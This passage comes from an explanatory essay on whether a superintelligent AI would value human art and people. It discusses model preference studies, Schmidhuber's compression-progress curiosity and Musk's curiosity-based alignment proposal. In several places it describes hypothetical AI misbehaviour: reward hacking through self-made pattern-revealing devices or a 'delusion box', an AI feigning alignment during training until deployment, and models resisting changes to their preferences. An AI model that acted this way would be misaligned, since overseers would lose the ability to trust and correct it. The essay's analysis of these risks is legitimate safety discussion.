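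Judges who could not see the promise preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when prompted differently. A plea about the importance of the competition produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time, and calling the model "world-class" rather than "skilled" did so 61.2% of the time. Offering to fund something plainly harmful made the work worse. The models therefore ranked outcomes consistently and could vary their effort, but their rankings did not determine how hard they tried. None of the outcomes involved art, and a model might care about novels in a way it does not care about sponsors. Still, anyone who claims that a model wants human literature to exist because it always picks literature from a list has to account for this result.

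Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found a closer connection. They compared what models said they preferred with where the models went in a virtual environment and which conversation topics they chose, and they added costs and rewards. Statements and behaviour correlated reliably, though the researchers remain unsure whether their methods measure anything about welfare. The two results are compatible, because a model can choose consistently whenever it has to choose and still not try harder for the things it would choose.

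### Whose writing models prefer

How models judge texts might also show whether they have a taste for human art. When they don't know who wrote what, most results suggest that they prefer machine writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 short stories by people with 100 by five language models. Human readers and a language model rated the stories blind on eleven qualities. The human readers gave the machine stories significantly higher marks for authenticity and elaboration, but saw no clear difference in the other nine qualities. The model preferred the machine stories on all eleven and gave every one of them full marks for creativity.

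The surprise ratings count especially against the idea that an AI would treasure human unpredictability. For the human stories, the model's surprise scores barely correlated with the readers' scores (rank correlation 0.01). Readers who found a story surprising also tended to find it creative, but the model's creativity ratings were unrelated to its surprise ratings and correlated most strongly with its ratings for elaboration.

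Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found a similar leaning in practical decisions. They took 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description, and had five models write rival descriptions. The same models then decided which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to suggest buying. They saw every pair in both orders, because some models favour whatever comes first. The table gives the percentage of choices that favoured the item with the machine-written description.

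| Item | People, GPT-4 text | Models, GPT-4 text | People, GPT-3.5 text | Models, GPT-3.5 text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 36 | 89 | 29 | 66 |
| Papers | 61 | 78 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | 58 | 70 | 57 | 56 |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, but the gap for products is too large to dismiss easily. It may have little to do with art, however, since it comes from advertisements and is smaller for film plots, which are the nearest thing to literature in the study.

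The models apparently did not favour their own work in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the published counts and checked whether each model gave an extra advantage to its own descriptions. Pooled over the three kinds of item, the advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected an advantage of 5 points. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the question matters to the company's business, but anyone can recompute the figures. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin's survey of newer work on self-preference found small and inconsistent effects, including one test of twenty judges in which eight favoured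 their own texts and nine marked them down.

Models also seem to be biased towards AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* that models predicted salaries about 10% higher when a job's title was changed to an AI-related one and every other detail stayed the same.

An AI that liked machine prose could still have inherited that taste from people. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts by expert writers with excerpts by AI. The 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the human prose by roughly eight to one on quality, while the 516 general readers leaned towards the AI's. So an AI that absorbed human taste would have to absorb some particular group's, and the more common taste may be for AI prose.

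Models' judgments of a text depend heavily on whether they are told a human or an AI wrote it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same dull story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of thirty of the exercises, then asked 556 people and 13 models which version better matched each style. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. This fell to 29.8% with correct labels and rose to 64.1% when the researchers swapped the labels, presenting GPT-4's text as the human's. The difference between correct and swapped labels was 34.3 percentage points for the models and 13.7 for the people.

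The models also changed their reasons to suit the label. In a science fiction exercise, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words when the text carried his name and called the same words excessive when it carried GPT-4's. Another exercise forbids the letter e, but GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Models picked that faulty text 28.9% of the time when it was labeled as a machine's work and 63.9% of the time when it was labeled as a person's.

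Haverals and Martin conclude that the models absorbed a human prejudice against artificial creativity, partly through the ratings used to train them. Their experiment is the best evidence so far that a model can inherit a preference for human authorship itself, which better machine art would not automatically satisfy. That preference is close to Scott Aaronson's reason for not framing AI pictures. But the models had no way to check the labels, so the experiment cannot distinguish a preference for texts that people wrote from a preference for texts that carry a person's name. The difference would matter a great deal in a superintelligent agent. An agent with the first preference would look after its copy of Queneau, while an agent with the second could satisfy it by labelling any text as human work. Even the first preference is for books and their history, so the work of dead authors such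 as Queneau, who died in 1976, can satisfy it.

### Whether a near miss would be good enough

People disagree about whether a superintelligent agent built from models like these would keep any recognisable taste for human art. The forum post *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* starts from an exchange in which someone asked Yudkowsky whether an AI that had killed everyone might at least do something amusing or cool, instead of making paperclips. Yudkowsky said no. The post asks why training could not produce a near miss, an AI that had lost some of what people care about and kept the rest.

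Natural selection favours animals that spread their genes, but no reptile could have understood what a gene is, so animals evolved simpler drives that happened to spread genes, such as a desire for sex. The post argues that training an AI likewise settles on the first goal that works well enough. Nearly human values are extremely complicated, and a vast number of simpler goals would earn the same reward. The post compares hoping for nearly human values with hoping that puddles on a countertop will reassemble into ice cubes.

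Some commenters were unconvinced. One pointed out that evolution has no foresight and still produced many people who want children for their own sake, which is not far from wanting to spread their genes. Another said that developers do aim at human values, so they are quite likely to miss only by a little, as a rocket aimed at Mars would. The reply was that an AI with some unrelated goal might play along during training and appear to be on target until it was deployed. Another commenter argued that real training does not simply search for the simplest goal, and that goals that form early can shape what the system learns later.

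The ice-cube argument is weaker for an AI trained to predict human writing than for one trained from scratch on an arbitrary task. A model that predicts human writing well already contains a detailed picture of human tastes, so a goal that refers to those tastes need not be complicated. A near miss is therefore a realistic possibility, but this doesn't make it likely, because "write whatever gets a high rating" is also a simple goal and would lead to much the same behaviour in training. And if Heylighen is right that language models have no goals of their own, a model would apply its inherited taste when asked but would never pursue it as a goal.

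Yudkowsky and Soares go further than the forum post. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that even an AI with almost human values would probably turn out badly. An AI with every human value except a love of novelty, for example, would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They are responding to the hope that an AI will pick up millions of minor preferences from human writing, that one of these will be for treating people kindly, and that a superintelligence could satisfy it with a billionth of the universe. They reply that having some human values is very different from having all of them at low strength.

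They also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another. People who love nature might still, given the power, get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly edit them to suit its other preferences. By the same reasoning, an AI that liked novelists but liked tidy prose more might preserve the novelists and alter them to write tidily.

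The harm done by a distortion in an AI's inherited taste depends on how the distortion is distributed, as well as on its size. In a simple model, the AI scores each work by adding its merit in human eyes to a quirk of the AI's own taste. If merit and quirk are independent and follow the same bell curve, with an average of zero, a work that scores 6 will have, on average, 3 points of each. Searching harder for high scores raises both, so the AI would go on producing work that people admired. But if extreme quirks are much more common than extreme merit, the highest-scoring works would get nearly all their points from the quirk, and people would find them no better than average. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect expect the second case, because a superintelligence could make things far stranger than anything in its training. Experiments on present models can't settle this, because none of them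 can search nearly as widely as a superintelligence could.

Neither machine has much reason to favour existing human works, which were not made to suit its quirks. Tutone and colleagues may have measured a small example of this. Their judge learned about stories largely from human writing, yet it ranks model-written imitations above the originals.

### Whether later training would remove it

An AI could also lose its taste for human culture before it became powerful. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) suggests that art and music may come mostly from people's drive to signal to one another, and that music may be a by-product of how the human brain works. Nothing would protect such things in an AI ruthlessly optimised for some specific goal. The essay also considers a happier future in which machines make art that people can understand no better than a caveman could understand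 *Ulysses*.

The preferences of current models are fairly easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to choose as a simulated panel of American citizens would, and its new political preferences carried over to questions outside the training data. Developers could presumably add or remove a liking for poetry in the same way.

A model might come to object to this. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, larger models were less willing to accept futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially their strong preferences. The researchers stress that this does not show models actively resisting change. The result does fit the titanium-cube argument for keeping one's goals. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect a stray preference for people's freedom to vanish once an AI starts to reflect and modify itself. These claims are consistent if the AI begins with competing drives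 and has to sort them out. The cube-maker has only one goal to protect, but an AI with a strong drive to finish its work and a weak one to read novels might protect the first by dropping the second.

Some preferences seem to persist despite training that ought to discourage them. Developers have good commercial reasons to want models that will alphabetise a list without complaint, and they train models to be helpful with such tasks. Yet in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the more capable models tended to show a stronger aversion to them.

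## Art as a source of new patterns to compress

An AI that inherited no taste for human art might still seek art out if its designers gave it a drive that art happens to satisfy. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has been working on such a drive since 1990. It rewards an agent for *compression progress*, the number of bits the agent saves when it finds a shorter description of what it has already seen. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) argues that this one drive also explains the essentials of curiosity, science, art, music and jokes in people. If that is right, a superintelligent agent with the drive would have much the same reason to listen to music as people have.

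### How the agent earns its reward

The agent starts by storing everything it observes and does. Schmidhuber calls this data "holy" because the agent has nothing else to learn from. He estimates that even a human brain would have room for it. A long life lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds. If half of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses held six bits each, they could store about 100,000 bits for each second, comparable to a film of reasonable resolution.

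The agent then uses some of its computing time to look for shorter ways to describe this record. For example, storing every pixel of every frame in a video of a falling apple takes many bits. A program that models how things fall can predict most of the third frame from the first two, so the agent needs to store only the program and the pixels that the program gets wrong. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber describes the history of physics as a series of discoveries that each allowed the same observations to be stored in fewer bits. Kepler found that the recorded positions of the planets lie roughly on ellipses, Newton described the motion of both planets and apples with one law, and Einstein accounted for the small deviations from Newton's law.

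Whenever the agent gets better at compressing its record, it receives a reward. If L_old(h) is the number of bits that its old program needs for the history h, and L_new(h) is the number that its improved program needs, then

reward = L_old(h) − L_new(h)

Both programs have to work on the same history. That history keeps growing, so an agent that compared yesterday's total with today's would usually seem to be getting worse at compression.

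Finally, the agent chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward over the rest of its life. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) illustrates this with an environment full of red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new, easily learned geometric pattern, and every blue box contains random noise. The agent soon learns to open the next red box, although it has never seen the pattern inside.

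Schmidhuber defines beauty and interest in similar terms. Write B(D, O(t)) for the beauty that an observer O finds in some data D at time t. Interestingness, I, is the rate at which that beauty changes:

I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Something can therefore be both beautiful and dull. A simple tune that the agent knows by heart is beautiful because it takes very few bits to store, but dull because the agent can't compress it any further.

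Schmidhuber's 2008 definition of beauty is confusing because it makes beauty B proportional to the number of bits required to encode the data D, so the longest description would be the most beautiful. But he then writes that the most beautiful of several comparable patterns is the one with the shortest description, and he had already called compressible data more beautiful in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007). The formula makes sense if beauty increases as the description length L decreases. Interestingness is then −∂L/∂t, the rate at which the agent saves bits, which agrees with the reward.

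A single work can therefore give the agent only a finite total reward. If the agent's description of a novel shrinks from L₀ bits to L₁, then to L₂ and so on, its rewards are (L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + …, which add up to L₀ minus the final length. The text of *Persuasion* takes up about four million bits, so compressing it can never give the agent a total reward greater than that, however often the agent rereads it. The novel could add to the agent's reward indirectly, by revealing a pattern in other data the agent has stored, such as its observations of people falling in love.

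### Darkness and white noise

Schmidhuber's agent is bored by a dark room, where every observation is the same, and by a screen of white noise, which nobody can predict. The room would suit an agent that wanted only short descriptions, and the noise would suit one that wanted only surprises. The invented figures below illustrate why Schmidhuber's agent finds both boring. Each row is a stream of a million bits.

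| What the agent observes | Bits needed at first | Bits needed after study | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total darkness | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| White noise | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A song in an unfamiliar style | 800,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| The same song, the tenth time | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned rewards for prediction errors, on the assumption that an agent learns something wherever it makes mistakes. But such an agent can get stuck observing random noise, because it will keep making errors there. In 1991 he began rewarding improvements in prediction instead.

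Something similar is true of current AI models. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2025) found that a model's error in predicting the next piece of text is a poor guide to whether it is doing any interesting computation. The error may be low because the text is trivial, or high because it contains random detail that the model can ignore. How well the model could predict its own future internal states was a better guide.

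What counts as noise depends on the observer. The digits of pi look random to anyone who only counts how often each digit appears, yet a short program generates all of them. An agent therefore has to guess which puzzling things it will be able to learn, and Schmidhuber expects it to give up on those it has failed to learn so far or that would take too much effort.

This counts against the idea that an AI would treasure people for being unpredictable. A teacher's erratic grading is random, so it gives the agent no pattern to learn. A student's habit of underestimating how long essays take does follow a pattern, but the agent would soon learn it. People would hold this agent's attention only if they kept doing things that it could not predict yet but would soon learn to predict.

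### Music, paintings and jokes

Schmidhuber thinks good art gives its audience new patterns to compress. A listener should choose a song that is strange enough to contain something unexpected but familiar enough for them to work it out quickly. This rules out a song they have just heard ten times in a row, and also one whose rhythm and tonality are completely unfamiliar. Schmidhuber suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is harder to hear, and that people who have studied it like it more because they can hear that structure more easily.

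A painting or a joke can combine familiar things in a new way, so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than its parts do separately. In a live blog of one of Schmidhuber's talks, The New Atlantis (2009) reports that he opened with a joke about condemned prisoners, in which a German's last wish is to make a speech and an Englishman's is to be executed before the German. According to his theory, the listener laughs on discovering that the second wish follows from the first. Schmidhuber gives the same explanation for the "idiotic grin" he saw in the mirror whenever he made progress at juggling.

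Artists get the reward too. Schmidhuber drew a woman's face from a very simple geometric plan and a butterfly beside a vase from a pattern of circles. He found it extremely rewarding to discover the rules after hundreds of failed attempts. He sees little difference between this and science, except that a scientist states the new regularity formally, while someone looking at a painting may only feel that something now makes sense. The same drive would give a superintelligent agent a reason to make art as well as to look at other people's.

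The New Atlantis's reporter offered Jackson Pollock's *Autumn Rhythm* as a counterexample, arguing that even if there are fractals behind the painting, people marvel at the paint and not at the equations. Schmidhuber could answer that the pleasure comes from finding the regularity, and the equation is only what remains afterwards. But that answer makes it hard to explain why people go back to a favourite painting for decades. His theory does exclude some pleasures, such as loving a song because it was playing during a first kiss. Most of his evidence about art is anecdotal, and he proposes experiments to test whether people's enjoyment peaks while their predictions are improving fastest and vanishes once those predictions are perfect.

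Even if the theory is wrong about people, it could still describe an AI that someone might build. That AI would enjoy the learnable patterns in human art, but its favourites could be very different from ours. Schmidhuber expects artificial observers to differ in computing power, and therefore in what counts as good art for them. A listener who could hear all of Schönberg's structure at once would presumably get bored with his music as quickly as people do with a jingle.

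A superintelligent agent may also have less use for the way people pace their art. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) points out that people are bad at waiting, valuing a reward r that is t days away at roughly r/(1 + t). Offered 10 today or 15 tomorrow, they compare 10 with 7.5 and take the 10. Offered 10 in thirty days or 15 in thirty-one, they compare 0.32 with 0.47 and choose to wait, but when the thirtieth day comes they will switch to the 10. An agent that discounts the future by the same fraction each day never reverses its preference like this.

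Looks suggests that people therefore most enjoy art that stops them from consuming all its surprises at once. A detective novelist who hides the murderer's identity until the last chapter helps impatient readers by making them wait. An agent with consistent preferences could plan its own reading, so it might find the delay pointless.

### How long people would stay interesting

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber predicted that curious AIs will, at least at first, be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, and will want to understand both completely. This follows from his theory, since a civilisation contains a vast number of patterns that a newcomer has not learned yet.

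This also implies that the fascination will end. "Once they understand it, they lose interest," Schmidhuber said in the same interview, adding that the most interesting sources of information for AIs will then be other AIs. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay for Scientific American, he was less optimistic even about the early stage. He expected some AIs to remain fascinated with life as long as they don't fully understand it, but most to be more interested in space, because the Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He doesn't expect people to play a significant role there.

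An agent might even leave before it fully understood people. In *Position*, a 2026 conference presentation, Schmidhuber and Herrmann define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect if it keeps engaging with something. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) give the full argument in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, where they examine whether past progress predicts future progress. They prove that expected progress depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was, and they tested their results on three very simple systems that can, in principle, run any computation. This work did not involve art or people, but if the rule carries over, an agent that went a long time without learning anything new from human culture would have good reason to stop looking, even if there was something left to find.

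Schmidhuber has another reason for expecting AIs to be most interested in other AIs. He told BCG, a consulting firm, in 2017 that most beings, such as politicians and frogs, are mainly interested in those like themselves, because they share goals and can cooperate or compete. He finds this reassuring, since people are smarter than ants and have not wiped them out. On the podcast he called it a sort of "protection through lack of interest".

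That is a much weaker protection than fascination would be. People rarely set out to kill ants, but they do build motorways over anthills. Schmidhuber expects AIs to need matter and energy and to keep expanding, so people's safety would depend on these being easier to get elsewhere. He also doesn't expect every AI to be curious in his sense. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicts that once a recipe for self-improving AI is public, many users will give such AIs many different goals, often conflicting with those of humans.

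### A machine that hides a pattern and reveals it

Even while the fascination lasted, human culture would have to compete with other sources of compression progress. Yudkowsky raised this problem in the questions after Schmidhuber's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, and retold the exchange in a 2016 lecture that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *AI Alignment*. He granted that science helps an agent compress what it observes, but said the agent would make far more compression progress by building a machine that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

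The arithmetic is simplest with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short secret number, called a seed, into a long string of digits that looks random. Suppose that a device picks a 128-bit seed, hides it, and prints a million bits. The agent can find no pattern in them, so it has to store all 1,000,000. Then the device reveals the seed. The agent can now delete the million bits and keep the seed, with a short note to run the generator on it. Leaving out the note, it saves

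1,000,000 − 128 = 999,872 bits

and it can repeat the trick with a new seed whenever it likes.

By comparison, a sonnet of 600 characters takes up 4,800 bits at eight bits a character. The agent could save no more than that on the text, even if it understood the poem so well that it needed no bits to store it. One revealed seed saves as much as 208 such sonnets would at that maximum, and Shakespeare's sequence has only 154. Even this overstates the saving from a sonnet, because an agent that knows English can already guess many of the letters from the ones before. If it needed only one bit per character to begin with, it could save at most 600 bits.

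The trick would still work for a more intelligent agent. There are 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An agent that tested a billion billion every second would need more than five trillion years, on average, to find the right seed. If it had a much faster computer, it could use a longer seed, since each extra bit doubles the search time. It would only need a generator that it couldn't break.

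Looks, who credits the objection to Steve Rayhawk, worked out how the trick's success depends on the way the agent scores descriptions. Suppose the agent counts only a program's length and can run programs for as long as it likes. It can then store the first few hundred bits of the output with a program that tries every seed until one reproduces those bits. This description is already short before the device reveals anything, so the reveal saves almost nothing.

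Schmidhuber also proposes a measure that adds one bit each time a program's running time doubles. Searching through 2¹²⁸ seeds then adds only about 128 bits, and Looks puts the gain from the reveal at no more than the logarithm of the seed's length. (Counting both the stored opening bits and the search time gives a gain closer to 128 bits, which is still tiny next to a million.) But an agent that can't carry out the search can't use a description that depends on it. Looks observes that compression progress is intended for agents with limited computing power, which are exactly the agents the device works on.

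A great poem may change how its readers see everything else, which Schmidhuber calls "art as an eye-opener". His reward covers the agent's whole history, so a sonnet that revealed something about jealousy might shorten the record of every jealous person the agent had observed. If it saved one bit on each of two million observations, it would beat the device, but only once. The agent would need another insight of the same size to match the device's next reveal, and the device could produce thousands of reveals while the agent was looking for one.

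Another possible reply is that the agent learns nothing of general use from a seed, so designers could reward only improvements that carry over to data it has not seen yet. The agent would then get no reward for learning a seed, because the next device would use a different one. But it could still build Schmidhuber's red boxes and, without people's help, fill each with a pattern that follows some new and learnable rule.

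Looks prefers to weight compression progress by the kind of data, so that savings on random-looking digits count for nothing and savings on the contents of books or pictures of human faces count in full. He thinks people have similar weights, which is why they care so much about faces and relationships. This would give an agent a reason to prefer the sonnet, but the reason would come mostly from the weights its designers chose rather than from curiosity. The designers would also have to choose the weights carefully, or the agent might exploit them by painting portraits with a million freckles positioned using a hidden seed.

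Yudkowsky and Soares use the device in *Taking the AI's Perspective* (If Anyone Builds It) to illustrate a more general mistake. They think Schmidhuber asked how an AI that loved simple explanations might get some from people, and never asked how it could get as many as possible. If a person can already think of something that works better than keeping artists, the AI wouldn't keep artists, and a superintelligence could presumably think of something better still. Their reply about the AI that loves symmetry has the same form.

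They support it with an experiment from the late 1970s in which Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with small populations. The beetles ate as much as before, but some laid fewer eggs or took longer to grow up, and others became cannibals that ate larvae. Biologists had once hoped that such selection would produce animals that restrained themselves for the common good. Selection among beetles is very different from planning by an AI, so this is only an analogy, but it illustrates well how a process can meet a target in a way its designers would never have chosen.

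### Curiosity as one drive among several

Yudkowsky and Soares describe Schmidhuber as wanting to give superintelligent AIs a single overriding goal, to find simple explanations for everything they have seen. Whatever he proposed in 2009, his paper is more modest. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set by others, and that curiosity can help them do this. When external rewards are rare, an agent that explores for its own satisfaction may learn things that later help it earn those rewards. Schmidhuber reports that in his experiments from the 1990s and early 2000s, curiosity rewards could substantially speed up such learning.

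Simply adding other goals would not answer the objection. In the simplest version of Schmidhuber's design, the agent maximises the sum of its external reward and its curiosity reward. Suppose it gets 1,000 points for a day's work and one point for every thousand bits it saves. A single reveal earns 999.872 points, so two earn more than a day's work. An agent that could arrange two reveals in less than a day would have no reason to work, and even less reason to read a sonnet for 4.8 points.

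Designers could prevent this by capping the curiosity reward at, say, 50 points a day. The agent would then go to work, because one reveal would earn all 50 points and a second would earn nothing. But it would not need the sonnets either. It might read them only if building the device took more effort than reading what was already in storage. It could then earn its daily 50 points by reading eleven sonnets, and would finish Shakespeare's in two weeks.

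People may show that other drives can keep curiosity in check. They make some things, such as crosswords and magic tricks, solely to hide a pattern and then reveal it, but few people do nothing else. They also get hungry, miss their friends and, if Looks is right, care much more about some patterns than others. On the podcast, Schmidhuber suggested that evolution also weeded out people who were too curious. An AI with a similar mixture of drives might enjoy both the device and the sonnet in moderation, but its designers would have to get the mixture right.

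The objection fails against an agent that values compression only as a means to something else. Learning the seed of a device it has built for no other purpose will never help it charge its battery or cure a disease, so the million saved bits are worth nothing to it. Schmidhuber thinks that a sufficiently general problem solver would discover that curiosity is useful, and such an agent would value curiosity only as a means. He recommends building the drive in anyway, because discovering it from scratch could take a huge amount of computing. But an agent that maximises its total reward will pursue the built-in reward as an end, even though its designers may see it as a means, and the device is an excellent way to get that reward.

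An agent that is curious only for practical reasons would judge a sonnet by how useful its information was, not by how many bits it saved. Such an agent could find 4,800 bits about how people fall in love quite useful if it still had to deal with people, but useless otherwise.

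## Whether a curious AI would find people interesting

Compression progress is only one way to define curiosity mathematically, and an AI built on another definition might study very different things. This matters because Elon Musk has proposed making superintelligence safe by making it curious.

### Musk's proposal

When Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. Aiming for curiosity also meant he did not have to choose a moral code for the AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes him asking whose morality a programmer would use. He also worried that an AI taught to be good could become the opposite,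 a failure called the Waluigi effect after Luigi's wicked counterpart in the Super Mario games.

In November 2025 Musk told the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath that the three most important things for AI were truth, beauty and curiosity. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he thought truth would keep an AI sane, because an AI forced to believe falsehoods would reach terrible conclusions, and curiosity would help it to support humanity. He found beauty harder to describe, "but you know it when you see it". Quotewise, a collection of quotations, has a stronger, undated version, "If AI cares about those three things, it will care about us." But in the Kamath interview he still expected an AI to support people because a world with them is more interesting than one without them, and that argument didn't depend on beauty.

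Musk gave a fuller version on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and he argued that an AI with this mission would want to know where humanity was going, so it would want humanity to continue. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that people are also trying to understand the universe and are not spreading chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees, although they could have exterminated them. (Chimpanzees are endangered all the same.)

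Patel also objected that people might be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. In the best part of his case, Musk replied that getting rid of humanity would free resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all of them identical. The AI would also lose all the information associated with humanity and never see how people might have developed. He called this a matter of probability rather than certainty, and he did not expect people to control an AI far more intelligent than they are.

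Musk was still recommending curiosity later that year. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October, he said that a superintelligence might have as little interest in ruling people as people have in interfering with chimpanzees in a forest. 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) reports that he also said a curious AI might prefer to see humanity develop and spread to other planets. In December he praised a different goal, which he had heard years earlier at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) reports that an AI with this goal would maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. People could benefit from this even if the AI did not find them interesting.

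Musk has not formally defined "interesting", but his examples suggest that something is interesting if it teaches the observer something, and becomes boring once the observer has enough data. He told Kamath that SpaceX throws away its boring simulated rocket flights because nobody learns anything from them. Tesla already has plenty of data on driving along a straight road on a sunny day, so it looks for simulations of two cars nearly colliding on a small winding road in bad weather. As the Tesla example shows, an interesting event may be unpleasant for the people in it.

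### Surprise and information gain

Researchers often measure the surprise of an observation e as −log₂ P(e), where P(e) is the probability the agent gave it beforehand. An observation the agent was certain of scores 0 bits, one it gave a 1 in 2 chance scores 1 bit, and one it gave a 1 in 1,000 chance scores about 10 bits. An agent rewarded for surprise looks for the observations it expects to predict worst.

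Information gain measures how much an observation changes what the agent believes. The agent begins with several hypotheses about how the world works and gives each one a probability. Write h for a hypothesis and H(e) for the average surprise of the next observation. Then:

expected information gain = H(e) − Σₕ P(h) · H(e | h)

The second term is the average surprise that would remain if the agent already knew which hypothesis was true. Subtracting it leaves only the part of the surprise that helps the agent tell its hypotheses apart.

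Suppose an agent watches someone toss a coin it knows is fair. Each toss has an average surprise of 1 bit, so an agent rewarded for surprise receives 1 bit per toss forever. Knowing more about the coin would not reduce that surprise, so an agent rewarded for information gain receives 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

If the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, both agents have a reason to watch. The first toss has a three-in-four chance of coming up heads, so its average surprise is 0.811 bits. If the agent already knew which coin it was, the average surprise would be 0.5 bits. The difference, 0.311 bits, is how much the second agent learns about the coin on average. Ten tosses teach it 0.994 bits on average, and it can never learn more than 1 bit because there are only two equally likely possibilities to distinguish. The first agent gets about 6 bits of surprise on average from the same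 ten tosses and can expect more from every toss after that.

Even an AI rewarded for surprise would have little reason to value people for being unpredictable, because it could get far more surprise from a computer. A person who picked at random from a thousand equally likely actions every second would supply about 10 bits of surprise a second, while an ordinary computer's random-number generator can supply many millions.

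### The noisy TV

Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a 2018 paper, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They trained agents in 54 environments, most of them video games, and rewarded them only for errors in their predictions. Many of the agents learned to play quite well, partly because losing sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The researchers then put a television in a maze and gave the agent a remote control that switched to a random channel. The agent could never predict the next picture, so it could get a reward just by pressing the button. It learned to reach the goal of the maze much more slowly than it did without the television.

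Later methods changed what the agent had to predict. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, also from 2018, Burda and colleagues used a second neural network, with fixed random settings, to turn each screen into a list of numbers. They rewarded the agent for its errors in predicting those numbers. The numbers depend only on the current screen, so the agent doesn't have to predict what will happen next, and its errors shrink as that kind of screen becomes familiar. The method beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which points are so rare that earlier agents had often scored nothing.

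In 2019, Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta trained several predictors and rewarded the agent for visiting places where they disagreed. If the next picture is random, the predictors eventually settle on the same average guess and the reward disappears. This is close to rewarding information gain, with each predictor treated as a hypothesis.

Theory supports rewarding an agent for information gain instead of surprise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that an agent rewarded for surprise does badly in a world that contains chance, because noise distracts it from finding out which world it is in. In a world without chance, both kinds of agent do well. Information gain is surprise minus the surprise that would remain if the agent knew the true hypothesis. If every hypothesis determines exactly what will happen, no surprise would remain,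 so information gain equals surprise.

This makes it difficult to define an agent that ignores static but wants to see humanity's future. An agent can treat a coin toss as chance, or as a fact that was settled in advance and that it hasn't learned yet. If it treats the toss as a fact, every toss gives it new information, and the noisy TV becomes interesting again. Suppose the agent knows everything general about how societies develop, and wonders only whether this one will have a golden age of opera in the year 2400. If it treats the answer as chance, it has no reason to wait for it. If it treats the answer as a fact, it will want to learn it, but it will want to learn next week's lottery numbers just as much. Musk's AI would watch people for their own sake only if they could still teach it something general, or if its designers had made it care more about facts about people.

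### Agents that want only knowledge

The AI researcher Laurent Orseau has worked out what a *knowledge-seeking agent*, whose only goal is to reduce its uncertainty about the world, would do. He introduced a version rewarded for surprise in 2011, and he and his colleagues introduced one rewarded for information gain in 2013. Most learning agents have to divide their time between exploring and using what they have found. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a knowledge-seeking agent can spend all of its time exploring.

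Orseau also co-wrote Google DeepMind's report on superintelligence, in which Genewein and colleagues make several hopeful claims about agents that seek information gain. One is that such agents would not deceive themselves for long. In 2011 Mark Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace what it sees with anything it likes. An agent that wants high scores can use the box to show itself high scores. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) compares this to rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains, and notes that Ring and Orseau's formal-looking arguments are not complete proofs.

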